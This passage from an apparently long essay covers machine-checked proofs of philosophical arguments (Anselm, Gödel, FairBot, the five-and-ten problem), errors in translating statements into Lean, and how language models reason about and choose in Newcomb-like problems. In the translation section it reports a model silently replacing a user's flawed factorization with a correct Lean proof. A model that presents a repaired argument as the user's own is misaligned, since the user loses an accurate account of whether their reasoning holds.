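"There is" covers things that do not exist, such as Zeus, so the first premise does not assume the conclusion. The last premise ensures that at most one thing fits the description, which justifies the word "the."

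Twenty years later, Oppenheimer and Zalta gave the argument to PROVER9, a theorem prover for first-order logic. *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that PROVER9 needed only the premise that if God, the thing than which nothing greater is conceivable, does not exist, then something conceivable is greater than God. After studying the output, they wrote their own version of the proof. Suppose that God does not exist. By the premise, something conceivable is greater than God. But in their logic, nothing can be greater than "the F" unless there is an F. So there is a thing than which nothing greater is conceivable, and something conceivable is greater than it, which is a contradiction.

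Oppenheimer and Zalta had given PROVER9 an easier task than they realized. PROVER9 has no notation for phrases like "the F," so they had to paraphrase them. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), they explain that they had used one formula for two different claims. The corrected premise is that if God does not exist, then for *anything* that fits the description of God, something greater is conceivable. This is trivially true if nothing fits the description, so PROVER9 needs the other two premises as well. The one-premise argument that they wrote by hand is still valid in their original logic.

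Both formulas are plausible renderings of the same English sentence, but they differ in what an atheist has to deny. An atheist might hold that no conceivable thing is the greatest, just as no number is the largest. Under the corrected paraphrase, they reject the first premise and can accept the premise about nonexistence. In the one-premise argument, they must reject the premise about nonexistence, because on that reading it is true only if something fits the description. PROVER9 cannot determine which reading is Anselm's, or whether the premise is true on either.

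### The contradiction in Gödel's axioms

The logician Kurt Gödel left a more elaborate ontological argument in a manuscript dated 1970. It takes the notion of a "positive" property as basic and defines a Godlike being as one that has every positive property. Three of its axioms matter here:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that property is positive too.
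- Necessary existence is positive.

Gödel defined an *essence* of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

The contradiction comes from properties that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. A property like this necessarily implies every other property, because nothing could have it and lack the others. It is therefore an essence of everything by Gödel's definition. If anything had necessary existence, something would have to be different from itself, so nothing can have necessary existence. Necessary existence therefore also implies every property. Since it is positive, every property and its negation are positive, which contradicts the first axiom.

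*Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller 2022) describes how the inconsistency was found. Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo had formalized the argument and run Nitpick, a program that looks for a simple model in which all the axioms are true. Nitpick found one for a variant by Dana Scott, a logician to whom Gödel had shown the argument, but none for Gödel's own version. They then tried LEO-II, a theorem prover, which derived a contradiction. Their paper *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* dates the discovery to 2013 and reports that they took a long time to understand the machine's proof. The philosopher Robert Adams had come close to finding the inconsistency when he noticed that a property false of everything would be an essence of everything, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent.

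Scott's definition fixes the error by adding a short condition that a thing must have its own essence. This rules out properties that nothing can have. With this change, the provers confirm that a Godlike being necessarily exists if the axioms are true. In *Odifreddi* (2022), a mailing-list exchange with Benzmüller, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the error a "minor, fixable bug".

Other questions are harder to settle. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, point out that some of Gödel's earlier notes contain the missing clause, so nobody knows whether he left it out on purpose. They also show that changing the definition of necessary implication restores consistency, and the provers' results don't favor either repair. Under both repairs, the axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true. Some philosophers have revised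 the argument to avoid this "modal collapse," but Gödel may have welcomed it. If the axioms are restated for negative properties instead of positive ones, the provers derive a necessary being that is "Evil-like." It has exactly the properties of Gödel's Godlike being, because a prover treats "positive" and "negative" only as labels. Philosophers still have to decide what a positive property is and whether the axioms are true of it.

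### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The argument for cooperating with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma does not cover an opponent that is similar but not identical. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study this case for programs that can read each other's source code. One simple program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. This is safe, but it means defecting against a program that differs by a single character. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent simulates it in turn, neither ever finishes.

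FairBot avoids both problems. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. PA is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express claims about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can already prove.

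The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ." Suppose ψ is provable. Then PA proves "if ψ is provable, then φ," and it also proves that ψ is provable, so it proves φ. Since we are assuming that φ holds if it is provable, φ holds. This shows that if ψ is provable, then φ holds. This is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ. Therefore ψ is provable, and φ is true. PA can carry out all of this reasoning.

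Now take two FairBots, which may be written in different programming languages. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1."

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | Anything that proves both statements proves each |
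| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

So both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. No parallel argument leads to mutual defection. FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out such a proof only if PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency. Real programs cannot search forever, but the result also holds for versions of FairBot that check every proof up to a sufficiently large length.

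Both proof assistants and AI systems can handle this material. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalizes nine such programs in Lean, which make 45 pairings, counting each program paired with itself. People first proved the outcome of each pairing, and an AI system then reproved 40 of the 45 without help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the approach to programs that are only partly transparent to each other. Its theorems depend on ten definitions, which readers have to check for themselves.

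Lean can verify that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and it can verify the outcomes of FairBot's games against other programs. It can also verify that FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, assuming PA proves only true statements. It cannot verify that proof search is a fair model of prediction, or that FairBot acts rationally.

The model of prediction here is quite far from ordinary life. People judge others by character and past behavior, and are sometimes wrong. FairBot makes no such errors, but it needs its opponent's full source code and may need an impossibly long computation. It also defects against opponents that cooperate but can't be proven to. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet." They see no direct implications for human beings. *Math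 for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way humans can't.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could defect and get more. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, though it may seem decent. They compare it to going out with a cold and infecting your friends to repay the virus for not having made you sicker. So they designed PrudentBot, which also demands a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of the unconditional cooperator. Proof does not establish that PrudentBot is the better program, because whenever two programs of this general type behave differently, a third exists that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so neither does best against every opponent.

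The theorem also gives a causal decision theorist no reason to abandon the theory. If I choose which program to submit, my choice affects my opponent, who will read the program, so CDT can recommend submitting FairBot. The theories disagree about what an agent should do when it is already playing and can no longer influence its opponent, and the proof establishes only what FairBot will do in that position.

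### Five dollars or ten

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent astray. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It has access to its own code and the code of its world, and it decides by looking for proofs about what each choice leads to:

```
World:  if Agent takes 5, return 5
        if Agent takes 10, return 10

Agent:  search for proofs of sentences of the form
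          "if Agent takes 5, World returns x, and
           if Agent takes 10, World returns y"
        if the search finds one with x > y, take 5
        otherwise, take 10
```

Given enough time, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect its search to find nothing in favor of the $5 and the agent to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent takes 10, the world returns 0." Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof with x > y and takes the $5. The world returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in classical logic an "if" sentence with a false antecedent is true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own logic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P, and the agent's search finds that proof.

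Every step of the derivation is valid, so a proof assistant would rightly accept it, and P is true of this agent. The fault lies in the agent's design, because the agent uses the "if" of classical logic to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a similar agent has been hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement instead of the best act. The objection has some force, because an agent that tried short proofs first and acted on the first comparison it found would take the $10 here. It is very easy to prove that taking 5 returns 5 and taking 10 returns 10. However, in a world whose workings are harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shorter one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a further weakness in an agent that accepts proofs from others, which is that a malicious proof searcher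 can get it to choose badly by giving it a valid proof.

Logical counterfactuals therefore need their own definition, and proofs can help test one. Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, had conjectured a connection between logical counterfactuals and proof length. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible actions. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 would yield 10.

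The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA cannot prove this, so the agent takes action 2. But PA can prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0." If the agent took action 1, PA would have proved that it pays 10, and would then also prove its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, and if PA is inconsistent, action 1 pays 0. Yet PA is consistent, so it seems that action 1 would have paid 10. The post argues that we should trust this intuition. The mathematics shows exactly what PA can prove, but the objection to the conjecture also depends on a judgment about what would have happened if the agent had taken action 1.

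### Certain theorems and disputed axioms

Much of the standard case for maximizing expected value also rests on theorems. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries and stated four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: a small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse a strict preference.
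- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a proof in Lean. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) does the same for a related theorem of Peter Wakker's, which represents preferences as sums of separate utilities. The theorems are therefore not in doubt, but people still dispute whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms.

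Independence is the most contested axiom. In a common version of a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Independence forbids this combination, because the choices differ only in the outcome that both options share with 89% probability, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

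In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. One of its axioms is much like independence. Savage initially had the preferences that Allais described, and on reflection decided that one of them was a mistake. Other people reflect on the same case and conclude that the axiom is wrong, because they think it is reasonable to value certainty. Both sides can learn from the theorem that they cannot keep all the axioms and the preferences too.

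Savage's theorem also fails to settle Newcomb's problem. In his framework, an act has an outcome in each possible state of the world, and each state has one probability, whatever the agent does. If the states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there," two-boxing is better in both. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong," with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, one-boxing has a much higher expected utility, as in EDT's calculation. Causal theorists object to the second description because, once the prediction is made, the agent's choice affects whether it is right. That is a good reason for anyone who already thinks that causal influence is what matters, but it concerns how to apply the theorem, so checking the proof in Lean does not help to assess it.

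### Errors in translation

Before a machine can check an argument, someone has to write it in a formal language. Language models now do much of this work. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates what can go wrong with three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, has a maximum. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, but only one is right. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty. The theorem is that some point has a value at least as great as every point's. The remaining version reverses the two quantifiers, so the claim becomes that for every point there is some point whose value is at least as great. This is trivially true, since each point's value is at least as great as itself. A theorem prover would prove it at once, and the result would look like a proof of the original theorem.

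Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often such errors occur when a language model translates 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their system, which gave GPT-5.2 search tools and feedback from Lean, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted the translations of only 57.7% of the statements as faithful. Human reviewers checked all the rejected translations and confirmed errors in 54 of them, so at least 27% of the system's 198 well-formed translations did not state what the textbook stated. Feedback from Lean contributed to these errors by helping the system produce more translations that compiled, nearly half of which the judges rejected.

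Mistranslation is becoming a minor problem for ordinary textbook mathematics, because newer models do much better. When each model had a single attempt and GPT-5.2 was the judge, it accepted 83% of translations from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations, but a further review by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 itself found real errors in only 4 of these.

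People make these mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that a standard test of theorem proving contained formal statements that left out conditions or were easier than the originals. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) recommends combining several checks, since none is enough alone. One check has a model translate the Lean statement back into English without seeing the code's comments. Another looks for theorems with vacuous proofs. A check of this kind might have caught Gödel's mistake, since anything follows from his 1970 axioms.

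It is less clear how well these methods would work for philosophy. Lean's library defines "continuous" and "compact," but it has no standard definition of "predicts" or "rational." Reviewers can usually agree on what a textbook means, but people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may also disagree about whether a proposed definition is faithful. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, earlier work on faithfulness did not measure whether definitions matched.

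Translating an argument is also harder than translating its conclusion. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT-6 a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the correct factors. This helps a user find out whether the theorem is true, but not whether their own argument works.

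Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. For example, one estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the Lean version. The Lean code still proves the theorem, but it does not verify every step in the paper. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how well models translate reasoning, therefore requires that an invalid step remain invalid in translation.

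This matters more in philosophy than in most mathematics, because philosophers are often more interested in an argument than in its conclusion. If a model silently repaired an invalid step in Nozick's case for two-boxing, it would produce a valid argument that Nozick did not give. The repair might need an extra premise that one-boxers reject, and a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know to look for it.

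### Could AI advance moral philosophy by writing proofs?

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, has suggested that AI may be able to help with philosophical proofs even if it remains bad at most philosophy. He reasons that philosophical skill is generally hard to measure and therefore hard to train, but people can check a proof. An example of the kind of proof he has in mind is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose that each person's preferences and a social planner's preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the planner respects any preference that everybody shares. The planner must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of the assumptions.

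Dickens points out that the mathematics in such theorems is often fairly simple. The hard part is finding a set of assumptions that yields something new, and a model could try many more sets than a person could. He quickly tried this with Claude, in three sessions, and got three impossibility proofs.

One of Claude's proofs concerned the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorem that no ranking of possible populations satisfies a certain set of plausible ethical conditions. Its conclusion was that being uncertain between moral theories does not avoid the problem. Dickens found this idea somewhat interesting, though intuitively obvious, and the other proofs uninteresting. A result about value systems that give weight to both total welfare and individuals' worst complaints depended entirely on how Claude had defined complaints. Another result, that no AI agent could meet five reasonable requirements,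 was a special case of Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem that no society can guarantee both individual liberty and Pareto efficiency.

A harsher commenter objected that Arrhenius's theorem covers every ranking of populations, so it already applies to a person who is uncertain between theories but still ends up with a ranking. Claude had also introduced an axiom called "Agreement" that the proof never used, and the formal statement of an axiom in another proof contained an "e.g." The commenter had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, including the parts that most resemble mathematics. This may be because models learn from a lot of bad philosophical reasoning but not much bad mathematics. The commenter also doubted that philosophical proofs are rare, and guessed that perhaps 10% of analytic philosophy papers contain one.

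Three quick sessions are weak evidence about what today's models could do with the effort that went into the October results. Some of the faults would also be easy to prevent. Lean can flag assumptions that a proof does not use, and an axiom that contains an "e.g." cannot be written in Lean. Claude noted, without prompting, that the second proof depended only on a definition and that the third was a special case of a known result. Dickens therefore proposes having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs and another copy discard the trivial ones.

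This seems worth trying in decision theory, where a researcher could ask which attractive principles about predictors, copies and commitments are jointly inconsistent. Lean could confirm each inconsistency, and a model could probably remove most of the trivial ones. Someone would still have to check that the formal principles match the informal ones, and then decide which principle to give up. Dickens does not expect AI to be good at that decision.

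## How well models reason about Newcomb-like problems

Anyone who works on decision theory must be able to work out what a theory such as EDT or CDT recommends in an unfamiliar case, whether or not they accept it. This skill is simpler than judging which principle of rational choice to give up, and is needed first. Researchers have tested language models on it directly, and the best models now make very few mistakes.

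### What the test contains

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues, introduced the questions in November 2024. A team at the AI safety organization Redwood Research made the 2026 version, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. Most are original questions by Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory.

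Of these questions, 407 are capability questions, whose answers all decision theorists accept, and the other 130 are attitude questions, which they disagree about. Both kinds can concern the same situation. For example, whether exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is an attitude question, but what CDT recommends to one of the copies is a capability question, because even people who reject CDT agree that it recommends defecting.

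Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Cooper independently validated every question. They expect a model that answered everything correctly to score 100% or extremely close to it. Random guessing scores 40%, so the typical question must have only two or three options. Middling scores are therefore less impressive than they look, because a model that could solve half the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 70%.

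### A predictor and a sleep mask

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) includes a shortened version of one capability question. In it, Alice is about to enter a room where a predictor will play the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem with her. Should she buy and wear a sleep mask? The options are "yes," "no" and "not enough information."

The answer depends on how Alice makes decisions, which the shortened version leaves out. Suppose she follows EDT and the mask costs $10. The predictor fills the boxes after she buys or declines the mask, knows whether she is wearing it, and is right 99% of the time.

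Without the mask, Alice will see what is in the boxes. If both are full, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents, so she will take both. The predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so her expected payoff is only $11,000, the same as a two-boxer's in the original problem.

With the mask on, she faces the original problem again, where EDT recommends taking one box. She can expect $990,000, less the price of the mask, so she should buy it.

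A causal theorist will think that Alice makes a mistake once she is masked, because she leaves $1,000 behind. But the causal theorist should still agree that she ought to buy the mask. Wearing it changes what she will do, which changes what the predictor puts in the box, so the purchase causes her to end up richer. The same method gives the answer for an Alice who follows a different theory:

| Alice follows | Expected winnings without the mask | Expected winnings with the mask, less $10 | Should she buy it? |
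|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $10,990 | no |
| EDT | $11,000 | $989,990 | yes |
| FDT | $990,010 | $989,990 | no |

A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the mask. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when she can see that both boxes are full, so she has no use for a mask. (She does slightly better without one, because if the predictor errs and she sees that the second box is empty, she can take the $1,000.)

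A model could easily make several mistakes here. It might assume that free information cannot hurt, which is usually true but fails when a predictor responds to what Alice would do with the information. It might also conclude that Alice does not need the mask because EDT agents take one box, but they take both when the boxes are transparent. A model that favors FDT might answer that Alice should simply leave the $1,000, but an EDT agent would not follow that advice.

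### Scores up to August 2026

The 2024 models' scores on the capability questions varied enough for Oesterheld and colleagues to find that more capable models leaned toward EDT. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had "nearly maxed out" these questions, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In August, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, missing about eight of 407. They ran models at maximum effort and, when Fable 5 refused to answer, used Claude Opus 5's answer to compute Fable 5's overall index score.

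Later models can improve on this by at most two percentage points. One point is about four questions, so a small difference between two models near the top could easily be luck. The test can still detect weak models, but it can no longer rank the strongest.

Fable 5's score is also some evidence that the answer key is sound. If the two experts had made many errors, a model that reasoned well would have disagreed with them more often than Fable 5 did, which was about eight times. This assumes the model had not learned the key during training.

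### Could models have memorized the answers?

The 2024 paper was online well before Fable 5's release, so Fable 5's training data may have included some of the questions or discussions of them. The index has six authors, and two work at Anthropic, which built Fable 5. People at the company could therefore see the test, though that does not mean Anthropic trained on it. Models' training data also includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, which helps with the classic cases but less with original ones.

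Models may also recognize what kind of puzzle they are facing and guess what its author wants. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a report on an experiment with Kimi K2.6, quotes the model's reasoning about a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself. Among its reasons for cooperating, Kimi wrote that "many similar LLM prompt engineering puzzles are designed to elicit this cooperation." A model could also get some of DTBench's questions right by guessing the intended answer.

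Changing the numbers in a problem is a better test of whether models calculate. Kundu and colleagues told models how similar, as a percentage, another player's decision-making was to their own, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with that player. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got nothing. Suppose the other player does what I do with probability b, and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so EDT recommends cooperating when b is above 1/2. If the other player's cooperation brings me 3 extra points, cooperating is worth 5b and the threshold falls to 1/5.

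Several models followed this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B reached full cooperation at 60% to 80% similarity in the original game, and came close to it at 10% to 30% with the higher payoffs. A memorized answer to the prisoner's dilemma would not have changed with the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less coherent. In the original game, its cooperation rate peaked at 70% at 80% similarity, then fell to zero as similarity rose further, which neither CDT nor EDT recommends. But Haiku is a small model, and Kundu and colleagues used low reasoning effort where they could set it.

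Memorization probably explains little of Fable 5's score. Most DTBench questions are original, and a question like Alice's takes only a few steps of reasoning, far fewer than the mathematical problems that models now solve. Researchers could test this by changing a detail so that the correct answer reverses. For example, if Alice follows CDT instead of EDT, "yes" becomes "no," and a model that had memorized the original answer would get the new question wrong.

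### What multiple choice hides

A multiple-choice score depends only on the option a model selects, and a model can select the right one for bad reasons. Kimi's reasoning about its copy shows how this might happen. Kimi had to "hold" or "slash" (the equivalent of defecting). It wrote that the copy would reason exactly as it did, but then treated it as a risk that the copy would slash even if it held. It later wrote that its reasoning "does influence" the copy, and soon afterwards doubted that there was any causal link between their outputs. Decision theorists agree that there is none. Despite this confused reasoning, Kimi finally chose to hold, as EDT recommends.

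Kimi also wondered whether slashing might be safer if random differences made the two copies independent. In this game, each copy gets 1 point if both hold and nothing if both slash. If they differ, the one that slashes gets 2 and the other loses 1. Suppose each copy independently holds with the same probability c. Each copy's expected score is then c² − c(1 − c) + 2c(1 − c), which simplifies to c, so the copies do best when c is 1. Whether one copy should reason as if it controlled this shared probability is disputed.

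Models answering multiple-choice questions also don't have to state the problem precisely. Kundu and colleagues first told models only that they were "X% similar" to their opponent, and the models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways. Even with clearer wording, the models made different assumptions about what the opponent would do when it did not match them. Most often they assumed that it would defect, which gives the threshold of 1/2 in the original game. In a few cases they assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. Defecting is then worth b + 3(1 − b), and cooperation is better only when b is above 3/4. Each calculation is correct under its own assumption. Whoever writes a multiple-choice question has to choose the assumptions in advance, but in an open problem it is often unclear which ones are right.

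### What undisputed questions leave out

A near-perfect score shows that a model can apply competing theories correctly to cases it is unlikely to have seen. This is already useful to a philosopher who thinks they have found a counterexample to CDT, because they can ask the model whether CDT really gives the implausible verdict. The answer will usually be right, but a long argument may still need checking. If a model gets 98% of such verdicts right and its errors are independent, an argument that relies on twenty verdicts has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error.

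But the score is not evidence of good judgment on questions where experts disagree, because every capability question has an answer that they all accept. A model with a perfect score could work out what CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT each recommend in Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging without being able to give a good reason to prefer one theory to another. Cooper and colleagues' index also tests how well models judge arguments and how consistent their views are, and the best models remain well below the estimated ceiling on both tests.

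Experts can also disagree about what a single theory recommends. Critics of EDT often say that it forbids smoking when a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Its defenders typically deny this for realistic versions of the case. They argue that the urge to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, and that giving in to it adds no further evidence. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the dataset's creators say that they included very few such cases for this reason, and did not assume that EDT recommends abstaining.

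FDT poses a similar difficulty. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which Mowshowitz quotes, notes that the questions require only basic familiarity with decision theory and so do not cover FDT. The dataset's developers are thinking of adding more questions that separate updateless theories from ordinary EDT, but they doubt that they can separate FDT from an updateless version of EDT, because it is hard to construct cases where everyone would agree that the two differ. Even Kimi's game is contentious. One reader who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT should probably recommend defecting there. Settling that would require saying when two runs of a model count as the same decision procedure, which is part of the open problem of logical counterfactuals.

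## Whether a model's own verdict on Newcomb's problem is evidence

Current language models almost always take one box when they have to choose in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers lean toward taking two, and specialists in decision theory lean that way strongly. The best models rarely make mistakes about what each theory recommends, but how much their agreement supports one-boxing depends on why they agree.

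### What philosophers and models choose

In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers on 100 questions. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,071 answered the question about Newcomb's problem, while 714 skipped it or did not know the problem well enough to answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks the answers down by specialty. The table compares these answers with a 2013 poll of LessWrong, the online forum most closely associated with FDT and UDT, and with two informal tests of language models.

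| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 (1,071) | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists among them (48) | 21% | 73% |
| LessWrong users, 2013 (over 1,000) | 63% | 7% |
| Language models, June 2025 (9) | all | none |
| Language models, early 2026 (7) | all | none |

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports a 2025 test in which a blogger turned off web search and asked nine models, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" Eight chose one box straight away. Mistral Small first replied that it had no preferences, then chose one box when told to pick.

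*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* covers seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, and adds the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? All seven models answered one third. On this problem they agree with the specialists. In the 2020 survey, 54% of decision theorists chose one third and 8% chose one half, though only 13 answered. Every model that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking.

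These were one-off chats, and the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer. One forum user found that Claude Fable took two boxes under an ordinary prompt but one box when told to ignore what philosophers think.

A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behavior of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), analyzes 5,760 responses from 15 models to 64 problems that vary in story, payoffs and type. On average, the models supported EDT 84% of the time. But they scored 93.8% on questions about EDT and only 48.7% on questions about CDT, so some of that support may have come from models that could not follow the causal reasoning.

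DTBench's 130 attitude questions are broader still. Some are directly about copies and predictors, while others don't mention decision theory and are about choices such as whether to vote. The 2024 finding that more capable models leaned more toward EDT held whether capability was measured by general tests or by DTBench's capability questions. Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether capable models had the same leaning as weak ones and were merely better at acting on it. General capability still predicted a model's attitude after they accounted for how well the model understood the scenario.

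"EDT" is an imprecise label here because FDT gives the same answer to most of the attitude questions. When asked to name the correct theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

### Why the models might agree

One explanation is that models learned the answer from LessWrong and writing influenced by it. Several of the nine models in the 2025 test called the predictor "Omega," the forum's name for it, but none mentioned FDT. Companies also imitate one another's models, so a slight bias in one could have spread to the rest.

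The answers to a follow-up question in the 2026 test support this explanation. The poster asked whether the models would change their answer if the opaque box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1 million. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes in this case, and EDT and FDT recommend one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 99.95%. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Grok calculated the same two figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which none of the theories recommends. Grok's answer looks more like a memorized verdict whose justification no longer applies, though the poster calls it more principled.

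To test this explanation properly, someone would have to train a model on text without the LessWrong material and see whether it still one-boxed. Describing Newcomb-like problems in unfamiliar language would be a cheaper but less conclusive test.

Another possibility is that one-boxing sounds thoughtful to the human raters whose preferences companies use in later training. If so, a model that has only learned to predict text should lean less toward one-boxing than the finished assistant built from it. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison for other beliefs by giving a psychological questionnaire to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The finished version rated the world as significantly less good, safe and alive than the text predictor did. Later training can therefore change a model's stated views even when, apparently,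 nobody was trying to change them.

Companies also train models to be cooperative, which may lead them to one-box if that seems like the cooperative choice. This explanation is less convincing, because Newcomb's problem has no other player to help. In the blogger's pilot tests, models were also less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, which is the opposite of what a general urge to cooperate would produce. A case where cooperativeness conflicts with EDT and FDT would separate the two explanations. Suppose a model can give a stranger $1,000 at no cost to itself, but a reliable predictor has already paid it $1 million only if it forecast that the model would refuse. A model that is simply being cooperative should give the money, while one that follows EDT or FDT and wants the million should refuse.

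Finally, one-boxing may be correct, and the models may have recognized the better argument. That would explain the link between capability and EDT. A reader of an experiment on Kimi suggested gathering evidence on this by training a model out of its view, telling it what was done, and seeing whether it reasons its way back.

### Training Kimi to defect

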